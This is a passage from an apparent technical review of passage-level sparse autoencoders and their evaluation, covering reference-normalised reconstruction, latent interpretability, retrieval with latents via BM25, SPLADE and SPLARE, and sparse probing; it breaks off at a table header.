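A dictionary can't predict a passage it hasn't seen as well as it can reconstruct its own input, so Cross-Chunk would look bad on ordinary FVE. Wang and colleagues therefore divide each dictionary's FVE by that of a reference predictor with the same inputs and targets:

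$$\mathrm{RFVE} = \frac{\mathrm{FVE}_{\text{SAE}}}{\mathrm{FVE}_{\text{ref}}}$$

When the target is the input itself, the reference copies the input and has an FVE of 1, so Mean-Chunk's reference-normalised FVE (RFVE) of 93.8% equals its ordinary FVE. When the target is the neighbour, the reference is a dense network trained to predict $\mu_B$ from $\mu_A$. Its FVE was 0.677, so a Cross-Chunk dictionary with an RFVE of 100% would explain 67.7% of the variance in the neighbouring averages.

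Mean-Chunk's 93.8% doesn't mean that it keeps 93.8% of the information in the token activations, because its target is the average of the chunk. For a chunk of $T$ tokens, the variation in the token activations splits into two parts:

$$\sum_t \lVert h_t - \bar{h} \rVert^2 = T\,\lVert \mu - \bar{h} \rVert^2 + \sum_t \lVert h_t - \mu \rVert^2$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average over all text. The $T$ term measures how far the chunk's average $\mu$ lies from the overall average, and the last sum measures how much the tokens differ within the chunk. Mean-Chunk's score covers only the differences between chunk averages. If differences within chunks made up 80% of the variance in token activations, replacing each token's activation with the decoded average would explain about 0.938 × 20%, or 19%, of that variance.

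Der and colleagues tested their dictionary for turn averages on individual token activations. Its squared error, divided by the squared length of the activations, was 1.799, compared with 0.162 for a dictionary trained on tokens. An output of all zeros would have had an error of 1.

RFVE can also rise when a dictionary gets worse at both of its tasks. Wang and colleagues raised the weight on the neighbour's error in Joint-Chunk from 0.25 to 1.5 times the weight on the chunk's own error. FVE fell from 0.926 to 0.897 for the chunk and from 0.670 to 0.662 for the neighbour, but the combined RFVE rose from 93.55% to 93.78%. Joint-Chunk comes closer to the reference on the neighbour than on the chunk, so putting more weight on the neighbour raises the combined score.

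### How many latents stand for a concept?

To measure how common high-level features are, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary. For each latent, they gave a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten texts that strongly activated it. The latent passed if at least six of the texts shared a meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, was enough to explain the match.

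In Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of the latents passed the test, compared with 17.2% in BatchTopK and 16.8% in Temporal. The sampling error is at most about three percentage points, so the choice of which latents to sample can't explain the difference. Encoding passages makes high-level latents about twice as common, but they are still a minority in Mean-Chunk.

The label score is less convincing. For each description, the judge had to choose among four texts that activate the latent and four that don't. If $r^+$ is the share of active texts it selects and $r^-$ the share of inactive texts it rejects, the score is

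$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

A description that fits three of the four active texts and none of the inactive ones scores 0.86, while one that fits all eight scores 0. Cross-Chunk's descriptions scored higher than those of both token-level dictionaries. But the labelling model was prompted to describe the topic, style or purpose of a whole 128-token text and not to look for a trigger token. A latent for apostrophes would therefore get a description of whatever the texts happened to be about, which would score poorly. The score measures whether a latent has a good passage-level description, which favours the chunk-level dictionaries.

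The same descriptions affect the steering results. Wang and colleagues steered Qwen with each latent in turn, let it write up to 32 tokens, and had the judge rate how far the text moved towards the description ($C$) and how coherent it remained ($H$). Both ratings run from 0 to 100, and the score is

$$C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right)$$

Unchanged text scores 50. Mean-Chunk had the highest average over 1,000 latents. A token-level latent with a poor description could score badly even if it had a clear and predictable effect on the text. Wang and colleagues kept only the best result for each latent from at least five steering strengths, so the scores measure each latent's effect after tuning, and random variation in the judge's ratings probably inflates them somewhat.

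### Matching passages and sorting papers

Among the document tests, Cross-Chunk has its largest advantage in finding another passage from the same document. For each query passage, Wang and colleagues assembled 749 candidates of equal length, only one of which came from the same document. The query and that passage shared at most 10% of their combined vocabulary. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct passage among the top five for 77.0% of queries (recall@5), compared with 64.1% for Temporal, the better of the two token-level dictionaries, and about 0.7% for guessing. Mean-Chunk also beat both token-level dictionaries, by a smaller margin.

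This is good evidence that the codes contain information beyond shared words. But the task is very close to Cross-Chunk's training objective, which is to predict one passage of a document from another. Two passages can come from the same document without either being relevant to a question about the other, so the result may not hold for ordinary search.

Cross-Chunk also did best at sorting arXiv papers into eight fields. A simple classifier trained on its codes assigned 82.9% of papers from 2023 or later to the correct field. Cross-Chunk also did best on average when the classifier was trained on only 1 to 256 papers per field.

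Mean-Chunk had no such advantage when Wang and colleagues compared papers without training a classifier. After compressing the codes to 50 dimensions, they counted how many of each paper's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same field. They also assigned each newer paper to a field by a vote of the ten nearest older papers.

| Dictionary | Neighbours in the same field | Newer papers assigned correctly | Silhouette |
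|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 66.7% | 74.5% | 0.086 |
| Temporal | 67.8% | 74.4% | 0.102 |
| Mean-Chunk | 66.6% | 73.6% | 0.068 |
| Cross-Chunk | 70.6% | 77.4% | 0.100 |

Temporal had a marginally better silhouette score, which measures how well the fields separate overall. The token-level dictionaries also had purer neighbourhoods in economics and mathematics, while Cross-Chunk gained most in quantitative biology. The benefit in this test comes from predicting the neighbour, since encoding the chunk average without that objective did no better than encoding tokens.

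### Backtracking without "wait"

A token-level latent that seems to detect a kind of reasoning, such as backtracking (revising a plan after meeting an obstacle), may instead detect a word that often accompanies it. For backtracking, that word could be "wait", which also appears in sentences like "Please wait by the entrance".

Wang and colleagues had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning. For each kind, they used 400 passages to choose the latent in each dictionary that best picked it out, and kept 100 for testing. A latent counted as detecting a passage if its activation exceeded a threshold, set so that at most 5% of 208 ordinary documents exceeded it. The language model then wrote two variants of each test passage, one that kept the reasoning without the cue words and one that kept cue words without the reasoning.

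Temporal had the highest detection rate on the original passages, averaged over the five kinds of reasoning. Once the cue words were gone, Mean-Chunk's latent still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the latents from both token-level dictionaries detected under 5%. With 100 passages, the 66% is uncertain by about nine points either way, much less than the gap between the methods.

The variants, however, put the token-level dictionaries at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues identified words that activated the token-level latents, then removed them from one variant and required them in the other, but did nothing comparable for the chunk-level latents. The test is fair for their intended use, which is finding reasoning that lacks the usual words. It is weaker evidence of how often the token-level latents would fail on ordinary text.

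The overall scores are also less impressive than the backtracking result. Wang and colleagues average the detection rate without cue words and the rejection rate for cue words alone, over all five kinds of reasoning. The token-level latents scored 46.6% (BatchTopK) and 25.9% (Temporal), while Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0% at three settings of its neighbour weight. A latent that was never active would score 50%, because it would miss every real case and reject every false one. Joint-Chunk exceeded that baseline by only 9 to 14 points, and both token-level latents fell below it.

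Pooling affects these results too. The main test used each token-level latent's maximum over single tokens. When Wang and colleagues instead pooled BatchTopK's codes within 128-token chunks and reset the thresholds, its detection of the original backtracking passages fell by 31 points and its rejection of misleading cue words rose by 24. Temporal's results changed by no more than five points. The retrieval and classification tests pooled token codes only by their mean, so we can't tell from those tests how the maximum would have done.

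All of these results come from one layer of one model. The preprint's error ranges come from resampling test examples or latents, without retraining the dictionaries. Token-level dictionaries can vary considerably between training runs, so a single latent per kind of reasoning is a weak basis for comparison. The study also omits an ordinary Matryoshka dictionary, the design that did best on sparse probing in SAEBench. The doubling of high-level latents seems the result most likely to replicate, because it is based on a large random sample from each dictionary.

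### Averaging over a conversation turn

Der and colleagues' results for turn-averaged dictionaries support the idea that passage-level codes capture broad traits. They used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and dictionaries of 32,768 latents with 128 active. Claude summarised each of 2,000 assistant turns under 24 headings, such as topic, tone and certainty. A judge model then compared two lists of latent descriptions and chose the one that covered the summary more completely.

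The turn-averaged list won 87.9% of comparisons with four alternatives, and 79.7% against token codes pooled by maximum. But when the judge had to identify which of ten texts a list described, it was correct 95.0% of the time with maximum-pooled token codes, 87.0% with summed token codes and 73.9% with turn-averaged codes. Averaging keeps what describes a turn in general but loses much of what distinguishes it from other turns.

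The lack of a maximum-pooled baseline in Wang and colleagues' retrieval test is therefore more of a problem. Such a baseline might have narrowed Cross-Chunk's lead, though perhaps not by much, because the test was designed to exclude most of the shared words that make token-level detail useful.

The size of the turn-averaged advantage also depends on the judge and how it is prompted. In a check on the pairwise comparison, the win rate was 83.1% with Claude Sonnet judging normally but 49.1% when the researchers supplied the start of its answer. With the smaller Claude Haiku, supplying the start of the answer raised the win rate from 62.7% to 82.7%. A measure based on similarity between the descriptions and the summary gave 0.663 for turn-averaged codes and 0.647 for summed token codes, a much smaller difference.

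In one of Der and colleagues' examples, an answer wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The turn-averaged code included latents for wrong answers to such puzzles and for confidently stated false facts, while the token codes included only latents about digits and arithmetic. A code that flags such errors would be useful, but the puzzle latent might instead detect a type of puzzle that chatbots usually get wrong. Encoding a correct answer to the same puzzle would help distinguish the two.

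Turn-averaged codes can also support some causal analysis when the question is about turns, not tokens. Der and colleagues built attribution graphs with one node per latent per turn. A ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens has about 5,000 possible nodes across four layers, compared with 128,000 at the token level. To check the links, they added a latent's direction at every token in one turn and measured the change in a latent in another turn. The predicted and actual effects agreed for all their dictionaries, but less closely for the turn-averaged ones, which also explained less of the computation than the token-level ones.

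The main example traces a 14-turn conversation from refusal to repetitive nonsense, through latents for nuclear weapons and jailbreak attempts. The conversation comes from a 2023 dataset that predates Qwen-2.5, so another model must have produced the nonsense, and Qwen is only the reader model.

A nested dictionary can encode both turns and tokens. Half of its latents learn to reconstruct the turn average, and the full set learns to reconstruct each token. Its error was 0.116 on averages and 0.167 on tokens, close to the 0.097 and 0.162 of the two specialised dictionaries. Nested dictionaries also explained the most computation in the attribution graphs. However, they were worse at describing turns, winning only 31.5% of comparisons even with the better of two pooling rules.

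### One vector per reasoning step

Researchers have also tried passage-level codes on worked reasoning. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) averages activations over reasoning prompts, using GPT-2 Medium and only 256 latents, 13 of them active. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) encodes each step of a solution separately, without averaging activations.

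Their encoder is a small language model that reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step $s_k$. It turns its last activation into a sparse vector $z_k$. A second language model receives the earlier text $C_k$ and the vector, and has to write the current step. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid C_k, z_k, t_{<i}) + \lambda \lVert z_k \rVert_1$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_L$ are the step's tokens. Because the decoder already has the earlier text, the vector only needs to contain what the step adds. To test this, Yang and colleagues decoded vectors alongside the wrong earlier text. Judge models rated how little of the original context leaked into the output, and the averages were at least 4.91 out of 5.

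They then trained small classifiers to predict properties of the steps. The comparison below uses GSM8K maths problems unless otherwise marked as MATH-500, a harder set. The token-level baseline uses an additional trained network to combine a step's token codes.

| Property | Simple guess | Token-level baseline | Step-level, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Step-level, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in step length, in tokens | 28.04 | 25.79 | 2.10 | 2.02 |
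| First-token perplexity (lower is better) | 61.01 | 61.55 | 4.09 | 2.66 |
| Correctness | 70.49% | 74.38% | 78.58% | 80.55% |
| Correctness, MATH-500 | 70.65% | 86.88% | 82.74% | 86.24% |

The large gains in predicting a step's length and first token are expected, since the decoder needs both to reproduce the step. Correctness is a better test because the codes aren't directly trained to encode it. The step-level codes predict correctness better than the token-level baseline on GSM8K, but slightly worse on MATH-500.

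The encoder reads the finished step, so the experiment doesn't establish Yang and colleagues' conclusion that language models at least partly know whether a step is correct before they write it. The codes may still be useful for checking answers. Weighting a vote over 16 sampled answers by predicted correctness raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 16.6% to 19.4%, and Qwen2.5-0.5B's from 46.2% to 46.8%.

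These vectors are also less sparse than most. On average, 16% to 29% of their entries were active, and each vector has no more entries than the activation it comes from. Training also changes the encoder, so the vectors describe a model adapted to this task rather than the original Qwen or Llama.

### Keeping a code for every token

Temporal autoencoders aim for passage-level meaning without giving up token positions. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside 20% of the latents for high-level features and trained them to stay similar from one token to the next. For the high-level code $z_t^{(i)}$ of a token in text $i$, one half of the added loss is

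$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $N$ is the number of texts in the batch. The loss falls when a token's code resembles that of the previous token in its own text more than those of tokens in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the latents could satisfy the objective by having the same values everywhere. The other half of the loss compares the codes in the opposite direction.

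The added loss only slightly worsened reconstruction. On Gemma-2-2B, the temporal dictionary and Matryoshka both had an FVE of 0.75, BatchTopK had 0.76, and all three had a label score of 0.83. The temporal dictionary's high-level latents changed about a third less sharply between tokens than Matryoshka's. Classifiers using the temporal dictionary's codes were better at predicting the subject of exam questions, and as good or slightly worse at predicting parts of speech.

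Bhalla and colleagues then used the dictionary to compare preferred and rejected chatbot responses in a safety dataset. Alongside latents for violence and crime, they found latents for formal language and quotations. These led them to notice that the rejected responses tended to be longer, a pattern that a model trained on the data could learn by mistake.

Spreading the similarity over longer distances, by comparing each token with a randomly chosen earlier token instead of the previous one, raised accuracy at identifying which question a token came from by 11 points but lowered accuracy on parts of speech by 10. A single dictionary can hold both kinds of information, but with a fixed number of latents and active places, improving one can weaken the other.

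This division of the dictionary may also explain part of Temporal's low share of high-level latents in Wang and colleagues' test. They sampled from all 65,536 latents, although only 13,107 had been trained to stay similar between tokens. If all of those and none of the others had passed, the share would have been only 20%. Sampling the two groups separately would show whether Temporal's smoother latents, which have a value for every token, are as meaningful as Mean-Chunk's.

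## A test by document search

Document search tests whether a sparse embedding has kept what distinguishes one document from another. A search engine scores every document against a query and returns those with the highest scores. If the passage that answers a query has nearly the same vector as thousands of others on its subject, it will rank too low for anyone to find. Jiang and colleagues searched for properties, and Wang and colleagues searched for passages from the same document, using queries made for those experiments. Standard benchmarks give everyone the same queries and relevance judgements, which makes methods easier to compare.

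One such benchmark, MS MARCO, has 8.8 million passages, with about one marked as relevant per query. BEIR combines 15 datasets from different fields. Researchers usually score the top ten results. MRR@10 is 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant document, or 0 if the top ten contains none. nDCG@10 is the sum of the credits for all relevant documents in the top ten, each divided by $\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$, as a share of the highest possible sum. If the only relevant document is at rank 3, MRR@10 is 0.33 and nDCG@10 is 0.5. Recall@20 is the share of relevant documents that reach the top 20.

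### BM25 and SPLADE

BM25, a formula from the 1990s, is still a strong baseline. It adds up a contribution from each query word $t$ that occurs in document $D$:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(Q,D)=\sum_{t\in Q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f(t,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,D)+k_1K_D},\qquad K_D=1-b+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}$$

Here $f(t,D)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length, avgdl is the average length, and $k_1$ and $b$ are adjustable settings. The inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. For a collection of $N$ documents, $n(t)$ of which contain the word, it is

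$$\mathrm{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}$$

In a collection of a million documents, a word found in 1,000 of them has an IDF of 6.9, while a word found in 400,000 has an IDF of 0.4. Each repetition of a word adds less to the document's score. In a document of average length with $k_1 = 1.2$, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two by 1.38 and ten by 1.96, and the factor never reaches 2.2. In a longer document $K_D$ is larger, so the same count contributes less.

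BM25 is fast because it uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. A search only goes through the lists for the query's words. But BM25 can miss an answer that uses different words from the query. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* gives the example of a query about the "womb" of a pregnant woman, where the passage with the answer says "uterus".

SPLADE keeps the inverted index but uses a language model to choose the words and their weights. Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant (2021), in *SPLADE*, started from BERT, a model trained to guess missing words. At each token $i$ of a text, BERT can give a score $s_{ij}$ to every entry $j$ in its vocabulary of 30,522 words and word pieces. The original SPLADE adds these scores over the text:

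$$w_j=\sum_i \log\big(1+\mathrm{ReLU}(s_{ij})\big)$$

Each entry is a word, so nobody has to label it. For a passage about correcting bow legs, SPLADE gives "bow" a weight of 2.56 and "legs" 1.18, and drops "is" and "the". It also adds words the passage doesn't contain, such as "bones" (0.63) and "treatment" (0.35). The added words let a query match a passage that uses different words, but they can be wrong. For this passage, SPLADE also adds "arrow" (0.70), evidently because "bow" can also mean the weapon.

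The score for a query and a document is the dot product of their vectors, $\sum_j w_j(q)\,w_j(d)$. Training raises this score for relevant documents relative to irrelevant ones. It also adds a penalty, calculated over a batch of $N$ documents:

$$\ell_{\text{FLOPS}}=\sum_j\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_j^{(n)}\right)^2$$

If two words each average a weight of 0.5, together they add 0.5 to the penalty. If one averages 1 and the other 0, they add 1. The penalty therefore discourages the model from using the same few words for everything, which would make those words' lists in the index long and slow to search.

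### BM25 with latents in place of words

In *Latent Terms* (May 2026), Clavié and colleagues applied BM25 to latents instead of words. They started from retrievers, models already trained for search, and left their weights unchanged. For each retriever, they trained a TopK dictionary of 32,768 latents, with 16 active per token, on the last layer's token activations. They trained the dictionaries on web text, without search queries or relevance judgements.

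Each training run took under two hours on one A100 GPU. The paper's settings list 30 billion training tokens and three passes over them. Processing that many tokens in two hours would require a rate of 12.5 million tokens a second, so either the token count is wrong or the two-hour figure excludes part of the work.

To encode a text $x$, Clavié and colleagues add up the codes of its tokens and take the square root of each total:

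$$w_j(x)=\sqrt{\sum_i z_{ij}}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the strength of latent $j$ on token $i$. In the BM25 formula, $w_j(d)$ then takes the place of the word count, and the formula multiplies each latent's contribution by $w_j(q)$, its weight in the query. The table gives the average nDCG@10 on BEIR.

| Model | Its own scoring | BM25 over its latents |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
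| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT, without search training | not reported | 0.245 |

For comparison, BM25 over ordinary words scores 0.419 and SPLADE-v3, a later version of SPLADE, scores 0.502.

Contriever improves on 12 of the 15 datasets, but about 70% of its total gain comes from TREC-COVID, Touché and FEVER. Ordinary BM25 also beats Contriever by a wide margin on TREC-COVID and Touché, though it does worse on FEVER. Some of the gain may therefore come from BM25's scoring method rather than from the latents.

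For Nomic, the latents and the model's own scoring are effectively tied. Clavié and colleagues tuned the BM25 settings, but they also reported untuned results for Nomic on 14 of the 15 datasets. On those 14, the latents score 0.527 and Nomic's own scoring gets 0.530.

GTE-ModernColBERT does worse with latents. It normally keeps a vector for every token, finds the document token most similar to each query token, and adds up these similarities. Pooling the codes removes this token-by-token comparison. On MS MARCO alone, the score falls from 0.453 to 0.325.

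BERT's latents do much worse than the ordinary words in the same documents, which shows that a dictionary and BM25 can't produce a good ranking from just any token activations. The retrievers' latents do well largely because search training has shaped the activations they describe.

The improvement is largest on LIMIT, a benchmark designed to be easy for word matching and hard for methods that use one dense vector per text. Contriever's Recall@20 rises from 0.0265 to 0.510. Contriever's own scoring pools the token activations into a single vector, whereas the dictionary encodes each token before pooling and keeps up to 16 latents per token. BM25 still scores higher, at 0.949, which suggests that the latents recover much of what Contriever's single vector loses but still discard a lot of the information in the words.

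The scoring rule can matter as much as the code. On five BEIR datasets, Nomic's latents score 0.582 with BM25 and 0.381 with a plain dot product, while SPLADE-v3 scores higher with the dot product (0.568) than with BM25 (0.455). Clavié and colleagues attribute this to how often each entry is active. Like words in a language, a few latents are very common and most are rare, which is the distribution BM25's IDF is designed for, while SPLADE's training penalty has already evened out its weights.

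The common latents still carry some information. On MS MARCO, removing the most common 1% of latents lowered nDCG@10 by 1%, but removing the most common 10% lowered it by 8.3%. When Gemini 3 Pro sorted the latents by type, about a third stood for a particular word, such as "bridge". Another tenth stood for a narrow meaning, such as buying or purchasing, and most of the rest for a broad topic, such as archaeology. The dictionary therefore allows some exact word matching as well as matching by subject.

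### Sum or maximum

Search gives better evidence on pooling rules than the comparisons described earlier, but the best rule seems to depend on the scoring. Formal, Piwowarski and colleagues (2021), in *SPLADE v2*, replaced the sum in SPLADE with a maximum:

$$w_j=\max_i \log\big(1+\mathrm{ReLU}(s_{ij})\big)$$

MRR@10 on MS MARCO rose from 0.322 to 0.340. The average nDCG@10 on 14 BEIR datasets rose from 0.446 to 0.460, with a gain on every dataset except ArguAna, a collection of arguments. The comparison is imperfect because the newer model also started from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and the researchers chose the final checkpoint differently. Still, the maximum probably helps, since a smaller model would normally do worse.

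Clavié and colleagues found the opposite for latents scored with BM25. The maximum was consistently slightly worse than the sum, though they don't give figures. They suggest that the sum keeps evidence from weaker, repeated activations. BM25 may also be better suited to sums because it limits the effect of repetition and corrects for document length. SPLADE's dot product doesn't correct for length, so with sums a long document can get high weights because it has more tokens.

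*CASPER* (2025), a method for searching scientific papers, uses the maximum for vocabulary words and the sum for research concepts. Its reasoning is that one strong mention can show that a word matters, while an important concept should recur throughout a paper. This is sensible, but the results from SPLADE and Latent Terms don't test it directly, because those two methods differ in their scoring and training as well as in their entries.

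### Encoding the finished vector

Concept-Level Sparse Retrieval (CL-SR), the search method in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, pools each text into a single vector before encoding it into sparse latents. The vectors come from the retriever SimLM and have 768 numbers each. Park and colleagues trained BatchTopK dictionaries of 24,576 latents on the vectors for the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and half a million training queries.

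They also searched with the reconstructed vectors in place of the originals, a test that O'Neill and colleagues had left to future work. The table gives results on MS MARCO for the dictionaries with the fewest and the most active latents. In the intruder test, GPT-4.1 mini had to spot the one passage out of ten that didn't activate a given latent.

| Measure | SimLM's own vectors | 32 active latents | 128 active latents |
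|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0 | 0.190 | 0.107 |
| MRR@10 with reconstructed vectors | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.371 |
| MRR@10 with a dot product of the codes | – | 0.274 | 0.316 |
| MRR@10 with CL-SR | – | 0.343 | 0.368 |
| Accuracy on the intruder test | – | 85.9% | 76.4% |

A reconstruction that explained 89% of the variance lost about 10% of the MRR@10, and one that explained 81% lost about 20%, so the missing part of the vector matters for search. Recall@1000 fell by 1% to 2%, which means the relevant passage usually stayed in the top thousand even when it ranked lower. The loss was similar on two collections that the dictionaries hadn't been trained on, where the reconstructed vectors kept 83% to 94% of SimLM's MRR@10.

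Comparing the codes directly loses more. Leaving out the decoder's constant, the dot product of two reconstructed vectors is

$$\hat{q}\cdot\hat{d}=\sum_i\sum_j z_i(q)\,z_j(d)\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. A dot product of the codes keeps only the terms with $i=j$. If a query activates one latent for pregnancy and the answer activates another with a similar direction, the reconstructed vectors still partly match but the codes don't.

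CL-SR mostly makes up for this by scoring the codes with a version of BM25 that uses latent strengths in place of word counts. With 32 active latents, it scores higher than the reconstructed vectors, 0.343 to 0.328. These scores may be slightly too high, since Park and colleagues chose the settings using the same queries.

CL-SR also beats the version of SPLADE with maximum pooling, which scores 0.340 on the same test. Its advantage is in matching queries to passages that are worded differently. For 988 of the 6,980 queries, ordinary BM25 didn't rank the relevant passage in its top thousand. On those queries CL-SR scored 0.143 with the larger code, compared with 0.106 for SPLADE and 0.185 for SimLM. The MS MARCO comparison favours CL-SR in one respect, because its dictionary was trained on the passages it had to search.

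The results show that both designs can work, but not whether encoding tokens before pooling loses less than encoding the finished vector. Latents improved results for Contriever, where tokens were encoded, and worsened them for SimLM, where the finished vector was encoded. But Contriever's nDCG@10 on MS MARCO only rose from 0.359 to 0.366, and Contriever was a much weaker retriever to begin with, so it had more room for improvement. The codes also differ in size. CL-SR stores about 23 latents per passage in its small version and 65 in its large one, while Latent Terms can store up to 960 for a passage of 60 tokens. A fair comparison would train both kinds of dictionary on one retriever and the same text, and keep the same number of latents per passage.

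### Training the model around the dictionary

In *Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Formal, Louis and colleagues (2026) describe SPLARE, which follows SPLADE's training but replaces the scores for vocabulary words with latent activations from an existing dictionary. They applied the dictionary's encoder, which has about 131,000 latents, at layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B. They took the logarithm of the activations and the maximum over tokens, as in SPLADE v2, then fine-tuned Llama for search while keeping the dictionary fixed.

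Fine-tuning trains SPLARE to match relevance scores from a slower model that processes the query and document together. The loss also includes SPLADE's sparsity penalty. Without this training, a pooled text has a few thousand active latents, which is too many for fast search. After training, Formal and colleagues keep at most 40 latents for a query and 400 for a document.

The baseline, SPLADE-Llama, has the same base model and training but uses vocabulary words instead of latents, so this comparison tests latents against words much better than the others do. The table gives average scores out of 100 after training only on English data.

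| Search tasks | SPLADE-Llama (words) | SPLARE (latents) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Multilingual | 54.3 | 56.3 |
| Medical | 61.0 | 62.9 |
| Law | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| Code | 57.3 | 55.1 |
| Chemistry | 75.9 | 70.0 |

Latents have no overall advantage in English, but they help across languages. In one example, the query is a Tamil question about how many Indians died under British rule. SPLARE ranks a relevant English passage fourth, using latents for colonial powers and military casualties, among others. SPLADE-Llama ranks it 23rd and uses separate entries for "Indian" and "indian". When Formal and colleagues trained both models on data in many languages, the multilingual advantage shrank to 0.6 points, though it was still 2.4 points on a benchmark of queries in less common languages.

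On code, the most active latents were often too general to distinguish one program from another, probably because of the dictionary's training data. A dictionary trained on code might do better. In tests with Gemma-2-2B, search improved steadily as the dictionary grew from 16,000 latents to a million.

The latents are harder to interpret after this training, even though the dictionary is fixed. Their labels describe texts that activated them in the original Llama. Fine-tuning changes the activations that reach the encoder, and Formal and colleagues also changed Llama's attention so that each token can draw on later ones. The labels in the Tamil example are plausible, but one would have to check them against texts run through the fine-tuned model.

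### Why a good ranking can come from an unfaithful code

Contriever's latents rank documents better than Contriever itself does, so they can't be reproducing its ranking. Better search and fidelity to the retriever's output are separate goals. Park and colleagues measured fidelity for SimLM by correlating its document order with the order from the reconstructed vectors. The correlation was 0.93 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order. This is good evidence that the dictionaries keep most of what determines SimLM's ranking, although the losses in MRR@10 show that they change the top of the list.

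Search can also hide faults in a dictionary, because the same dictionary encodes both the query and the document. For example, the absorption gap in Gemma-2-2B would do little harm, since the latent for "short" would be active in both texts even though the latent for words beginning with S is not. Even a latent that mixes two unrelated features can help search if it is active on the right documents.

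A bad ranking is equally hard to interpret, because the code may have lost something important or the scoring rule may just use it poorly. For example, the score of Nomic's latents falls by a third when a dot product replaces BM25, although the codes contain the same information.

People can use the latents to predict what a retriever will do. Park and colleagues showed six graduate students pairs of passages, with the labels and strengths of the active latents, and asked which passage SimLM would rank higher. The students were right in over 90% of cases. They could also read the passages, so on most pairs they could have guessed from relevance alone. That guess would usually be wrong when SimLM had ranked a passage not marked as relevant above the marked one, but the students were still right on 92.1% of those pairs, so the latents probably helped.

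For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and left the correct passage, about viruses, out of the top thousand. The query and the wrong passage share a latent for the immune system. The correct passage activates a latent for viruses that need a host cell, but the query doesn't. These latents explain why the final vectors of the query and the correct passage didn't match, but not why SimLM failed to connect the query with viruses.

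## A test by classification

A search score depends on the scoring rule as well as the code. Classification depends less on that choice, because a classifier learns its own weight for each entry of the vector. The usual choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of a vector $x$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \cdot x + b)}}$$

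Logistic regression finds the weights $\theta$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. The input vector can be a sparse code or the raw activation that the code describes. Because the code is computed from the activation, it can't contain any information that the activation lacks. It can outperform the activation only if it makes the information easier for a simple classifier to learn.

### From a text to a score

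As in SAEBench, sparse probing usually starts by averaging each latent over a text's tokens, although some studies use only the last token's code. A dictionary often has far more latents than there are training texts, so the next step is to select a few. With $Z_{ji}$ for the pooled value of latent $i$ on text $j$, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ for the training texts with and without the property, the usual score for a latent is

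$$s_i = \left|\,\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j \in T_1} Z_{ji} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j \in T_0} Z_{ji}\,\right|$$

A latent that averages 0.8 on complaints and 0.1 on other texts scores 0.7. The experimenter keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores.

This rule favours latents with large values. A latent that averages 21 on complaints and 20 on other texts scores 1.0 and ranks above latents with smaller differences, although it may barely separate the two kinds of text. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each latent's values by its average strength when active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ignores strength and measures how much information about the label is gained by knowing whether a latent is active.

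The experimenter then fits a logistic regression to the selected latents, with a penalty on large weights. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tries 11 penalties, picks the one that works best on a fifth of the training texts, and refits the classifier on all the training texts. The final score comes from texts not used in any earlier step. Even the selection of latents must exclude these texts, because among tens of thousands of latents, a few will match the labels of a small set of texts by chance.

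A high score shows that a simple classifier can extract the property from the code, but not that the model uses it. The score may be low even when the property is present, if the property is spread over more than $k$ latents.

### 113 tasks, four difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues applied this test to 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They expected readable latents to help most when the training data was poor. A probe on raw activations can find the right direction by itself if it has plenty of good data, but when data is scarce, choosing from a short list of meaningful latents might keep it from fitting noise.

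The test used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents, with $k$ set to 16 or 128. Each classifier received only the last token of the text. The five baselines using raw activations were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared the dictionary probes with the baselines by selecting, for each task, the method with the best AUC on validation data and recording its AUC on test data. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with the dictionary probes added. Selecting on validation data prevents an experimenter from trying many dictionaries and reporting whichever happened to do best on the test data.

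| Condition | What varied | Effect of the dictionary probes |
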